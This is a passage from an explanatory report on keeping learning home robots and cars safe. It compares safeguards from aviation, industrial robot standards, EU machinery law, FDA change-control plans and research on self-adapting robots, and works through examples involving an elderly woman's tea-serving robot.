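Air accident investigators aim to prevent future accidents, and under international rules they don't apportion blame. They can do this because aircraft carry recorders and because investigators such as the NTSB are independent of the regulator. A regulator investigating its own approvals might be slow to find fault with them, as the Boeing 737 MAX case suggests.

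The NTSB already investigates some car crashes. Home robots have no comparable investigator. A single body could hardly investigate every injury, but it could examine serious cases and unusual patterns. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed fitting robots with an "ethical black box", modelled on the flight recorder. In a machine that adapts, the recorder needs to save the learned settings as well as the movements. If a car has learned to follow 0.8 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, and it overwrites that setting after a crash, investigators may never find out why it was so close. Hart warns that recorders in cars raise privacy problems that the industry hasn't settled, and a home robot that records in a bedroom would raise more.

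### Has aviation already solved these problems?

Some specialists think that carmakers are repeating aviation's mistakes. Hart says the aviation industry began by automating whatever it could and learned from accidents that this ignored the people involved, and that the car industry then started the same way. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) gives a similar warning to designers of autonomous aircraft. It quotes a 1976 list of faults in cockpit automation that includes pressure from commercial competition and a habit of automating things because it's possible, whether or not it's desirable. Banks and colleagues note that the problems researchers predicted for automated cars in 1996, with reliability, training and lost skills, have all since appeared.

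Others answer that driving differs from flying. Pilots have more training than drivers and usually more time to work out what has failed. Air traffic controllers also keep aircraft apart, whereas an oncoming car may pass two metres from a driver. Hart accepts much of this and adds that drivers vary far more in skill than pilots do, that roads are harder to simulate, and that carmakers change their software more often.

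These differences are a good reason not to copy aviation's remedies, but they make its failures a more serious warning. Banks and colleagues argue that if highly trained pilots still lose track of what their automation is doing, untrained drivers will too. Aviation has not solved the problem for its own pilots either. Gawron describes an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992 after its crew selected a descent of 3,300 feet per minute instead of an angle of 3.3 degrees. The two settings looked very similar on the display, but at a typical approach speed the one selected is about four times as steep. A 2013 working group found that pilots still confused autopilot modes.

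In the table, "whole" means that the safeguard would work in much the same way for a home robot or a private car.

| Aviation safeguard | Does it carry over? | In a home or private car |
|---|---|---|
| Certification of a fixed design | In altered form | Works for frozen models and manufacturer updates; personalised behaviour has to stay within a range that the maker has tested |
| No learning in service for safety-related functions | Whole | The robot may learn where to put the cup, but not which tablet to bring |
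| Type-specific training and regular checks | Not at all for most private users | Care agencies and remote operators can train their staff |
| Difference levels | In altered form | The maker assesses what each update demands of users, and holds back those that demand too much |
| Two-person crew | Not at all | A relative or carer can make occasional independent checks |
| Checklists | In altered form | The machine runs the list and can't learn to skip it |
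| Incident reporting without blame | In altered form | The machine adds its own data, because users may not recognise a fault |
| Independent accident investigation | Whole, for serious cases | Recorders must save what the machine had learned |

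## Which parts of industrial machine safety carry over?

Factory workers need less skill to stay safe than pilots do. A pilot has to fly the aircraft when its automation fails, but a worker near a conventional robot mainly has to stay out of its reach, and a fence can keep her out even if she knows nothing about robots. Factory methods are therefore a promising place to look for ways to protect untrained users. However, many of them work only because the robot does the same job every day in a place that strangers can't enter.

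### Design first, warnings last

Machine designers take protective measures in the order given in ISO 12100, a general safety standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). They first try to remove or reduce a hazard through the design itself. They then add guards and protective devices against the remaining danger. Finally, they tell users about any risk that is left. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, legally requires manufacturers to follow the same order.

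For the woman's robot, the three measures might look like this:

| Hazard | Design | Guards and devices | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scald | Serve the tea at 60 °C instead of 80 °C | A lid that stays shut if the cup tips over | Tell her the tea is hot |
| Wrong tablet | Use packs that a pharmacist has filled with one dose each | A locked compartment that opens only at the right times | Ask her to read the label |
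| Collision | A light, padded arm | Sensors that stop the arm on contact | Ask her to keep clear |

Cooler tea can still injure someone, but water at 60 °C takes around five seconds to burn a healthy adult seriously, compared with about one second at 70 °C. Older people burn faster because their skin is thinner.

Information is the weakest safety measure in any setting, because someone has to read a warning, understand it and remember it at the right moment. A factory owner can make up for this by training staff and checking that they follow the instructions, but nobody does that in a home. The daughter may read the manual when the robot arrives, but the carer probably won't, and the woman may forget what her daughter told her. The manual also describes the robot as it was when new, before it spent six months learning from three people.

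A lid protects a user from hot tea whatever she knows about robots, so a maker with untrained customers should rely on design and guards as much as possible. But learning can undo these measures too. If she complains that her tea is cold, a robot that learns from complaints may start serving it at 80 °C. The maker has to set the temperature limit where the robot's learning can't change it.

### What protects people around a factory robot

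Factories combine several safeguards, and they don't all depend on trained staff.

| Safeguard | In a factory | In the woman's home |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | A fence surrounds the robot, and opening the gate stops it | The robot has to come close to her, but the maker can lock up the tablets |
| Protective stop | A sensor detects a person and the robot stops automatically | Useful while the robot moves about, but not while it hands her a cup |
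| Reduced speed during teaching | The arm moves at no more than 250 mm per second | Works just as well |
| Enabling switch | The arm moves only while the teacher holds a switch | Works during lessons, but nobody holds the switch at other times |
| Trained staff | The employer decides who may enter the cell | Anyone may walk in |
| Validation after a program change | Engineers test the cell again | Nobody can do this after every correction |

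Teaching a robot at low speed carries over well because the robot can limit its own speed, however inexperienced the teacher is. At 250 mm per second, an arm moves 12.5 cm in the half-second a person might take to react, compared with 1 metre at 2 metres per second.

An enabling switch usually has three positions, and the robot moves only while the teacher holds the switch in the middle one. The robot stops if the teacher lets go or squeezes hard, because a frightened person may do either. This suits beginners, although someone with arthritis may struggle to hold the switch halfway.

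The European Union also allows a machine to run with a guard removed, but normally only in reduced-risk conditions and while the operator keeps holding a control. A home robot spends all day with no fence and a person within reach, which factories allow only briefly, so its limits need to be permanent rather than temporary.

A protective stop prevents a collision only if the robot begins it far enough from the person. If a robot moving at 1 metre per second takes half a second to stop, it travels up to 0.5 metres in that time. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the speed engineers often assume, covers another 0.8 metres, so the robot has to begin stopping when they are at least 1.3 metres apart. If a grandchild runs towards it at 3 metres per second, it needs 2 metres. A robot that always kept this distance could move around the house safely, but it could not hand the woman her tea.

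### How hard may a robot touch someone?

The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has one part on the robot and another on its application, which includes the tool, the object it handles and the surrounding cell. ISO (2025) published the current edition in February 2025. It requires more than 20 safety functions for the robot, up from just a few in the 2011 edition, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. The US standards body ANSI reports that the new edition divides robots into two classes and includes a test for the maximum force that a Class I robot can exert.

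The 2025 edition also calls for a "normal stop" function, which stops a machine safely at the end of a shift, for example without dropping its load, according to IBF Solutions, a safety consultancy. This would help the woman, because a robot that let go of a full cup whenever someone stopped it would be dangerous.

The revision also incorporated ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. It allows a robot to touch a person if the contact stays within limits on force and pressure. Pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, and force limits for contact over a large area.

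Engineers can turn a force limit into a speed limit with this formula:

*v* = *F* / √(μ*k*)

μ = 1 / (1/*m*ₕ + 1/*m*ᵣ)

Here *v* is the highest speed at which the robot may hit the person, *F* is the force limit and *k* is the stiffness of the body part it hits. The reduced mass, μ, combines the mass of that body part, *m*ₕ, with the robot's effective mass, *m*ᵣ, which is the mass of whatever it is carrying plus half the mass of its moving parts.

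The formula treats the body as a spring. An impact has an energy of ½μ*v*², and a spring that pushes back with force *F* has stored *F*²/2*k*. Setting these equal gives the formula.

Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg hits someone's chest. The specification's model gives the chest a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 N/m, so the reduced mass is 8 kg. The force limit is 140 newtons for sustained pressing and twice that, 280 newtons, for a brief knock. The highest speed is then:

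*v* = 280 / √(8 × 25,000) ≈ 0.63 m/s

This is about half of normal walking speed. The impact has an energy of about 1.6 joules and compresses the chest by about 11 mm.

Small changes in what the robot carries or whom it hits can lower the speed considerably.

| Contact with the chest | Force limit | Reduced mass | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm alone | 280 N | 8 kg | 0.63 m/s |
| The arm carrying 10 kg of shopping | 280 N | 13.3 kg | 0.48 m/s |
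| A frail person, if engineers halve the limit | 140 N | 8 kg | 0.31 m/s |
| The corner of a light tray | 120 N | 8 kg | 0.27 m/s |

A robot that learned to carry a tray could exceed the force limit without moving any faster than before, because the tray's corner lowers that limit. The corner touches only about 0.5 cm² of skin, and the pressure limit for a brief knock to the breastbone is 240 newtons per cm², which allows a force of only 120 newtons.

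In a factory, experts would assess the tray before anyone used it. Eder and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066 requires them to assess the hardware, software, workspace and task in their finished form, which seems incompatible with teaching a robot new tasks on the spot. A home robot's maker could avoid this problem by setting a speed limit that suits the heaviest and sharpest objects the robot may carry, and making it refuse anything heavier or sharper. The robot would be slower than necessary most of the time, but the limit would apply to every movement it learned.

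### Whose bodies set the limits?

The pressure limits come from research at the University of Mainz in Germany. Researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt. The force limits come from a review of earlier studies. ISO intended both sets of limits for adult workers.

A frail person may need lower limits. Osteoporosis weakens bones, and blood-thinning drugs make bruises worse. Limits on pain at the point of contact also don't account for falls, which even a push that barely hurts could cause. Under the specification, designers should prevent contact with the head wherever practicable, but a seated person's head may be level with a standing robot's hands.

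Eder and colleagues also point out that the effects of contact vary greatly between people, and suggest that a robot might need calibrating for its particular operator. This could work for measurements such as height and reach. But how easily an 84-year-old's ribs break can't be tested safely, so the maker needs to set a cautious limit that assumes the user is frail. The halved limit in the table is only an illustration, and choosing a real one would require better data on older people.

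Limits on force, speed and energy carry over from factories better than any other safeguard. They work even if the user has never heard of them, and they don't depend on what the robot has learned. But they protect the user only from being hit or squeezed. A robot that stays within them can still spill hot tea on the user or hand over the wrong tablet. A 250 ml cup of tea at 80 °C holds about 45,000 joules of heat above body temperature, compared with the 1.6 joules permitted in a collision.

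Cars can't use contact limits either. A 1,500 kg car at 100 km/h has about 580,000 joules of kinetic energy, so its maker has to prevent the collision or protect the people inside. The invented car can still borrow the idea of a fixed limit that learning can't change, such as a minimum following gap.

### Ten corrections a day

Process plants such as refineries and chemical works also have to control changes to already approved machinery. In 1974, workers at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, removed a cracked reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe without a proper engineering review. The pipe failed two months later, causing an explosion that killed 28 people.

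Plants now use a procedure called management of change. Under US rules for highly hazardous chemicals, a plant must have written procedures that cover the technical reason for a change, its effect on safety and who authorises it. Before restarting the equipment, the plant must tell the affected workers about the change and train them.

If the woman, her daughter and the carer correct the robot ten times a day between them, they make 3,650 changes a year. Reviewing each change for half an hour would take an engineer 1,825 hours, about a full working year, for a single robot. Explaining each change to all three people, at five minutes per person, would take another two and a half hours a day. The robot would also have to wait for approval before making the tea.

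The US rules let a plant skip the full procedure for a "replacement in kind", such as swapping a worn valve for another that meets the same specification. A robot's maker could treat any choice within a tested range, such as the six cup positions suggested earlier, in the same way. Adding four arm speeds and three cup sizes would give 72 combinations, which engineers could easily test. Testing the settings together matters because a cup position that is safe at a low speed may not be safe at a high one.

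Most of the ten daily corrections would probably fall within such a range, but a request to carry a new medicine would not. The robot should refuse that request until someone with the authority and knowledge to assess it has done so. Management of change therefore carries over for unusual changes, much as a regulator might approve a planned set of software updates in advance, but it can't cover every correction.

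### Can a learned component perform a safety function?

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with whether protective systems work when needed. Its basic standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. A SIL 2 function that operates continuously must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

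To show this by testing alone, a maker would need about three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. The function would have to stay the same throughout, as it does when certifying a frozen model.

The software guidance in IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, and against software that reconfigures itself while running. The standard doesn't ban learned components outright. Its guidance covers only some uses of machine learning and long predates today's systems.

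ISO and the IEC published more detailed guidance in 2024 as ISO/IEC TR 5469. It classifies AI components by how they affect safety and by whether engineers can assure them. Existing functional-safety standards are enough to assure some components, others need additional methods, and the rest have no adequate method yet. ISO and the IEC have also been developing ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to turn this guidance into requirements.

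The simplest way for a maker to satisfy these standards is to keep learned components out of the safety functions. A conventional circuit can limit the force of the robot's motors regardless of what the robot has learned, and a software safety filter can check proposed movements in a similar way. This works less well for hazards that the robot has to recognise. A motor circuit can't detect that the person beside the robot is about to fall or that a tablet is the wrong one, and a camera system that detects these things will probably use machine learning.

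Makers can sometimes avoid relying on recognition. A barcode on each pack of tablets is easier to check reliably than the appearance of a loose white tablet, and a thermometer can detect hot tea. Where no such substitute exists, the maker should freeze the recognition model and test it before each update.

### ISO 13482, the standard for care robots

The industrial standards don't cover the woman's home. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a working draft from April 2026, explains that industrial robots work where the public has little or no access, whereas people of any age or ability may use service robots. The draft would set requirements common to both kinds of robot, but it is still at an early stage.

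The standard that comes closest to covering the invented robot is ISO 13482, which ISO published in 2014 for personal care robots. In June 2026, ISO still listed the new edition as a final draft awaiting approval.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), an earlier draft of the revision, covers personal and professional service robots. For most hazards, it has separate clauses on safe design, protective measures, information for users and testing. Some clauses deal with autonomous decisions, and others with collisions, cybersecurity and whether people are aware of the robot. In a footnote, ISO warns designers to consider whether standard data on approach speeds and body measurements apply to the robot's intended users, especially elderly people and children.

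The draft doesn't apply to robots that are medical devices, so a maker that sold its robot for managing a patient's treatment might have to follow medical-device rules instead. The draft also leaves out cleaning robots and lawn mowers that other standards cover, and ISO has removed the clauses on robots that carry people.

### What the EU will require from January 2027

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Unlike most machine-safety law, it deals directly with machines that change after sale, under the term "self-evolving behaviour".

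An outside body must assess a safety component before sale if it has such behaviour and uses machine learning to perform a safety function. The European Parliament lists these components among six categories that require this assessment. A safety system of this kind built into a machine also needs it, but the assessment covers only that system. If a conventional circuit limited a robot's force, the robot wouldn't need outside assessment just because it learns where to put a cup. This gives makers a good reason to keep learning separate from safety functions.

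The European Union also places requirements on the machine's control system:

- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning.
- A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at any time.
- Software-based safety systems in such a machine must record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
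- The maker's risk assessment must include hazards that it can foresee from the way it intends the machine to evolve.

These kinds of rules suit the woman's robot because they apply to whatever her family teaches it. They also support two earlier conclusions about supervision, since makers must avoid designs that need long periods of concentrated monitoring and may use emergency stops only as a backup to other safeguards.

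But the Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it's unclear whether the term includes a frozen model that the maker trained with machine learning. A "defined task" is also easier to identify for a welding robot than for a humanoid that opens doors and fetches drinks. If a maker defined the task as "helping around the house", the limit would restrict very little.

The Regulation may not apply to some home robots. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment covers them. A robot vacuum is a fairly clear example, but lawyers could argue about whether a humanoid that serves tea is a household appliance. The Regulation also excludes cars, because they have their own rules.

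Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) reports that negotiators agreed in May 2026 on amendments that fully exempt machinery from direct application of the AI Act. The European Parliament kept the exemption when it approved the amendments on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (McGinley, 2026, *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act*). The Act's human-oversight rules therefore won't apply directly to a robot that counts as machinery.

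The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, an article by trade-union writers in Social Europe, argues that the Regulation currently has no equivalent to the AI Act's AI-specific obligations. This is true of matters such as training data quality, but the Regulation is more specific than the article suggests about what a machine may learn after sale.

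### Can a robot be too weak to help?

A robot that is too weak to hurt anyone may also be too weak to lift or steady a person. Eder and colleagues accept that some robots must be powerful, and therefore potentially dangerous, to be useful. Robear, a Japanese research robot from 2015 that could lift a patient out of bed, weighed 140 kg.

Suppose the woman weighs 60 kg and her legs can support two-thirds of her weight as she gets up from a chair. The robot has to supply the rest, about 200 newtons, which is more than the 140 newtons allowed for sustained pressure on the chest. If she fell and had already dropped 5 cm when the robot caught her, it would have to push up with about 740 newtons to stop her over the next 20 cm.

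This objection doesn't apply to a robot that only carries tea and tablets, since a full cup weighs less than half a kilogram. Makers shouldn't give such a robot the strength to lift a person. But the objection is serious for robots that give physical care, because a single force limit for every situation would rule out many of them.

If the woman asks for help getting out of a chair, it is reasonable to treat the lift differently from an accidental collision. With a padded support of 200 cm², a force of 200 newtons would produce a pressure of only 1 newton per cm², far below the level that hurts. The robot could use this much force only at very low speed, with the support in place and learning switched off. Low speed reduces the energy of an impact, but a slow, strong arm can still crush someone against a wall, so the robot would also need a safe way to release her.

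Another approach is to make the robot weak enough for its user to overpower, which is how ISO's 2024 draft defines a low-power wearable robot. This is sensible protection for a healthy adult, but a robot weak enough for an 84-year-old to overpower couldn't hold her up.

Catching a fall is harder still, because the robot would need to be fast and strong while close to a frail person. It would also have to recognise the fall within a fraction of a second, probably with a learned model, and if it responded to a false alarm it could knock the person over. Until engineers can show that a robot does this reliably, grab rails and hoists operated by trained carers are safer forms of support.

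## How can a change be checked before it reaches the user?

Limits on force and speed protect the woman from a hard knock whatever her robot has learned, but they don't show that it will put a cup of tea down safely. The maker needs test results to show that, and the robot may have changed since the tests.

### Evidence about an earlier machine

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The argument breaks a broad claim, such as "this robot can serve hot drinks to a frail person", into narrower claims that engineers can test. When the robot learns to put the cup somewhere new, some of these claims may no longer hold.

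| Claim | Evidence | After the robot learns a new cup position |
|---|---|---|
| The motors can't exceed a set force | Tests of a circuit that learning can't change | Still holds |
| The lid keeps the tea in if the cup tips over | Drop tests | Still holds |
| The robot hands over the cup without a spill | Thousands of handovers at the old position | Unknown |
| The user can reach the cup without leaning too far | Trials with older people | Unknown |

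The handover tests may have been excellent, but the robot has changed since then. The new position could be at least as safe as the old one, but the maker has no evidence either way.

### How many handovers are enough?

Suppose the maker wants to show that the robot spills hot tea on someone in fewer than 1 in 10,000 handovers. If the chance of a spill is *p* and the handovers are independent, the chance of no spills in *n* handovers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the maker finds the value of *p* at which a perfect record would happen only 5% of the time:

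(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is roughly *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The maker therefore needs 30,000 handovers without a spill. A single spill during the test raises the requirement to about 47,000.

One household that receives ten cups a day would take about eight years to reach 30,000. A thousand identical robots would take three days.

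The quick method works only if the robots are identical. If each has learned its own behaviour, the maker has 30 handovers from each of 1,000 different robots, and 30 good handovers show only that a robot's spill rate is below about 10%.

The pooled result is still evidence about the average robot, but one robot can be dangerous even when the average is safe. Suppose 997 of the robots never spill, and the other three have learned a habit that makes them spill once in 100 handovers. The average is about one spill in 33,000 handovers, well within the target, and the three-day test would have a 40% chance of showing no spills. Each of the three households could still expect a spill about every ten days.

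### Six ways to control a change

| Method | What the maker does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model with periodic updates | Tests each version once, then sends it to every robot | The robot can't adjust to its user between updates |
| Silent running | Runs the new version beside the old one, which stays in control | Nobody sees the results of the new version's actions |
| Simulation | Tries the change in a virtual home | The virtual home leaves things out |
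| Staged release | Sends the change to a few homes first | The first homes take the risk |
| Rollback | Keeps the old version ready | Someone or something has to detect the fault |
| Range tested in advance | Lets the robot adapt only among tested behaviours | Some users need something outside the range |

Silent running, also known as shadow mode, works well for checking recognition. If the old version identifies a packet as the morning tablets and the new one identifies it as the evening tablets, an engineer can check the picture to see which is right. It works less well for movement. If the new version would have put a cup 5 cm closer to the user, nobody learns whether she would have knocked it over.

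A simulator can show what might happen next, and it can run 30,000 handovers overnight. But the rule of three then gives a limit on spills only in the simulated kitchen. If the simulator doesn't model how tea sloshes, more runs won't reveal the spills that sloshing can cause in a real kitchen.

A failure outside robotics shows why updates should be released in stages. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers without staging it. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines. Many could not download the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. A maker that relies on rollback therefore needs to store the old version on the robot, which must be able to restore it without the new software or a network connection.

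Suppose a maker has 10,000 robots in homes, each making 10 handovers a day, and an update makes them spill once in 1,000 handovers. If every robot gets the update at once, there will be about 100 spills on the first day. If only 100 robots get it for the first three days, the maker can expect about three spills in that time, with a 95% chance of at least one. But if the update causes a spill once in 10,000 handovers, this trial has only about a one-in-four chance of revealing the problem. It could also miss harms that develop slowly, such as the effects of skipped tablets.

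The maker also has to decide whose homes get the change first. Starting with healthy volunteers reduces the risk of serious burns but is more likely to miss a problem that affects someone with a tremor.

Rolling a robot back to an earlier version limits how long a fault lasts, although it can't undo an injury such as a burn. If the robot personalises itself, the maker has to save the learned settings as well as the software. When a bad habit has developed over two months, there is no obvious date to go back to, so the safest choice is probably to restore the last set of behaviours that passed a test.

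Testing in advance every behaviour that a robot can learn deals with the pooling problem directly, because the maker then has evidence about each robot, whichever behaviour it learns. Testing each of the 72 combinations of cup position, arm speed and cup size suggested earlier with 30,000 handovers would take 2.16 million handovers, which 100 test robots could complete in a month if each made one every two minutes, day and night. Engineers could reduce the work by showing which combinations are most likely to cause a spill and concentrating on those. The tests would also need to include people who are unsteady or have poor eyesight, because a cup position can be safe for one person and not for another.

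### The FDA's plan for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a detailed process for approving changes to medical devices before manufacturers make them. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

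FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends a plan with three parts. The December 2024 edition had the same structure and explained each part at length.

The manufacturer first writes a plan describing what may change. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that engineers can test. The plan has to state how often changes will happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether they will be the same on every device or differ between hospitals or patients. If they differ, the manufacturer explains which local conditions justify the difference. For automatic changes, the agency suggests limiting how far they can go.

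The second part is a protocol for how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, evaluate and release the model. The manufacturer keeps the test data separate from the training data and sets the pass mark in advance. It compares each new version with both the previous version and the original device, so that small losses in performance don't add up unnoticed. If a change fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the problem, it records the failure and doesn't release the change. The FDA also asks how users will learn about changes, how the manufacturer will monitor devices in use, and whether it has a plan for rolling back a change.

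Finally, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then considers how the changes affect each other and what they do in combination.

A home robot that isn't a medical device doesn't need such a plan, but its maker could write one:

| Part of the plan | For the woman's robot |
|---|---|
| What may change | The robot may choose among six cup positions automatically after a correction; it may not change the tablets, their timing or the temperature of the tea |
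| How it is tested | The maker tests every position in advance, with every arm speed and cup size, and compares the results with the factory setting |
| What the impact is | A closer cup is easier to reach but also easier to knock over, especially if the robot has switched to a taller cup |

The FDA's hypothetical examples show how narrow a plan is. In one, a manufacturer sells software that helps primary healthcare providers assess skin lesions, and its plan allows the software to run on more phones and tablets. When the manufacturer then wants to offer a version for patients to use themselves, it needs a new authorisation, because the change introduces many risks that the plan didn't consider. The agency thus treats a move from professional to untrained users as a major change, even if the software does much the same job.

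Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that Patryk Dabek and colleagues identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had an approved plan. They see this as a missed opportunity and believe manufacturers face barriers that nobody has identified yet.

Among the plans that explained how users would be notified, 70% relied on changes to labels or instructions, which few families with a home robot would read. Only 33% relied on messages in the device's interface.

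### An insulin pump that adapts to its user

The FDA has also cleared a device that personalises itself in a safety-critical task. The iLet Bionic Pancreas, cleared in 2023, gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The FDA says its adaptive algorithm needs only the user's body weight to start. According to a device description published by Innolitics, the pump receives a glucose reading from a sensor and calculates a response every five minutes. One of its three controllers continually adapts to the person's underlying need for insulin.

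Users have little control over what the insulin-dosing system learns. MedTech Dive reported that they tell it whether a meal is larger or smaller than usual but can't change their doses. A home robot that changes its behaviour whenever someone complains gives its users much more control.

In a 13-week trial that the Bionic Pancreas Research Group published in 2022, 219 people used the device and 107 continued their usual care. Average blood sugar, measured by glycated haemoglobin, improved from 7.9% to 7.3% with the device and stayed at 7.7% with usual care. Severe low blood sugar was somewhat more frequent with the device, but the difference was not statistically significant.

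Each pump adapted to its own user, so the trial tested the learning rule rather than one fixed set of doses. A robot maker could do the same by giving 200 households a learning robot and counting injuries. This is a good way to find out whether a rule works for most people, but an average can hide rare failures. If the rule failed dangerously for one person in 1,000, a trial with 219 users would have only a 20% chance of including anyone affected.

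Another advantage of the pump is that its sensor measures something close to the health outcome, so the algorithm can correct a poor dose even if the user is happy with it. The tea robot, by contrast, learns mostly from what people say and do. It could at least check whether a tablet has left its compartment, but not whether the woman swallowed it.

### What the AI Act says about continued learning

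The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea to the FDA's. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk AI system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, the legal check that it meets the Act's requirements. Changes to a system that continues to learn after sale don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

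Article 15(4) restricts the learning itself by requiring the provider to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, and to deal with any such feedback loops. Such a loop could keep shrinking the invented car's following gap as car and driver adapted to each other, even if every step was within a documented plan.

The two articles are most useful together, but they leave more room for interpretation than the FDA's guidance. The Act requires a detailed description of planned changes and of how the system will continue to comply, but it doesn't require those changes to be specific and limited in number. A provider might therefore try to document "adapts to the household" as a planned change. For many high-risk uses, the provider also does the assessment itself, whereas the FDA reviews each plan.

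Like the Act's oversight rules, these articles don't apply directly to cars or to robots that count as machinery. They could still affect other care products, and they give the European Commission a model for the AI safeguards it has to add to the Machinery Regulation.

### RoboSAPIENS: checking each change automatically

A tested range can't help when a robot meets a situation its makers didn't foresee. RoboSAPIENS, a European research project, is developing robots that generate their own adaptations and check each one before carrying it out. The project runs from January 2024 to December 2026, according to AIODP's *RoboSAPIENS EU*.

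The project builds on MAPE-K, a standard design for self-adapting software that monitors a system, analyses what has changed, plans a response and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge. *Robotic Safe Adaptation In Unprecedented Situations*, by Larsen, Ali and colleagues, adds a step called Legitimate between planning and execution, making the design MAPLE-K.

One of the project's robots takes laptops apart. If a screw won't turn, the robot's software detects the problem, uses sensor readings and past cases to work out the cause, and plans a response, such as changing tools or pushing harder. The Legitimate step then tests the plan in a digital twin, a virtual copy of the robot and its surroundings, and may also run experiments on the real robot. The robot carries out the plan only if the plan passes, and the software stores the result for later use.

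The design also puts a separate "trustworthiness checker" between the adapting software and the robot, because a plan can pass its tests and still depend on a false assumption. For example, a ship may have to sail in a zigzag to collect data about how it handles, and the checker is meant to stop it from doing so near another vessel.

Larsen and colleagues put "guarantee" in quotation marks when they describe the safety this provides, because wrong sensor readings would give the robot a wrong picture of its situation. *Identifying Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Robotics with Large Language Models* (2025) lists the adaptation software itself as a source of uncertainty, alongside the robot's hardware and environment.

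Most of the published work so far concerns the design and ways to test it. In July 2025, *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) described the project as in an early phase, with researchers still building the loop into their robots. The paper presents a way to generate ship routes that should trigger adaptations, so that engineers can see whether the software chooses and approves suitable ones.

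Researchers also study whether the tests themselves are good enough. *UAMTERS* (2026) uses mutation analysis, in which engineers create faulty versions of a program and count how many the tests detect. If a set of tests catches 45 out of 50 planted faults, engineers have some idea of what it may miss. This is useful for the Legitimate step, which depends on the quality of its tests. In May 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (2026) was still presenting methods for identifying what could go wrong in the project's four robots.

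Fraunhofer IFF's *Reliable adaptable robotics for industry* announces a video of a case study in which people and robots work without fences. But NTNU, a Norwegian university in the project, says the results will be validated only in a laboratory (technology readiness level 4). No published trial appears to show how often the Legitimate step approves a dangerous change, and none of the four uses is in a private home.

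That missing number is important. Suppose the woman's robot proposes ten changes a day, 1% of them are dangerous, and the check catches 95% of the dangerous ones. The robot would propose about 36 dangerous changes a year and make about two of them. If the check also rejected 5% of the safe changes, it would refuse about 180 of the household's reasonable requests a year.

The check would also need a good model of the woman. A digital twin of her kitchen would have to predict whether she would lean too far for a cup or reach for it before the robot let go, whereas a digital twin of a laptop robot mostly has to represent screws and plastic.

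### Does checking defeat the purpose?

People who want robots to adapt freely have a strong argument against requiring approval for each change. The woman wants her cup moved today, and she will probably stop making corrections if each one has to wait for approval. It's also hard to find a suitable person to approve them, because an engineer doesn't know her kitchen, her carer doesn't know the software, and she may be unable to judge the risk herself.

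Testing a range of settings in advance avoids the wait, and for many preferences users give up very little. Suppose people like their cup somewhere between 5 and 30 cm from the table edge. With six positions 5 cm apart, no user is more than 2.5 cm from her ideal. Some drivers give up more under a minimum following gap, because a driver who wants 0.8 seconds can't have it, but the limit exists to prevent that choice.

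The range works less well for people with unusual needs. A robot might adapt in ten ways, with each range wide enough for 90% of users. If the ten needs were unrelated, only 35% of users (0.9¹⁰) would fit within every range. If each range suited 99% of users, about 90% would fit. Many needs are related, so the real figures would be higher, but Daniels found the same problem with his airmen. The people left out would often be those who most need a robot that adapts.

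New skills are also difficult to check. If the daughter teaches the robot to bring eye drops, the maker can't have tested every bottle and every way of handing it over. As with a new medicine, someone qualified has to check the individual change. A pharmacist or the maker's trained staff could review the request while the robot carries on as before, and the woman could wait a day or two for the answer.

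Requiring approval for every change would therefore defeat much of the purpose of personalisation, but limiting changes to a tested range would probably preserve most of the benefit for small, frequent adjustments. No one seems to have compared the two approaches in people's homes. A maker could get some evidence by recording, with the household's permission, how often users ask for something outside the range. If many users want the cup closer than the nearest tested position, the maker can test a closer one and add it in the next update.

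## Can fixed limits outside the learned part keep people safe?

Nobody can test every skill that a family might teach a robot. But a safety filter, a component that learning never changes, can check each movement just before the robot makes it. The filter sits between the learned controller and the motors, and alters or blocks any action that would break a stated limit.

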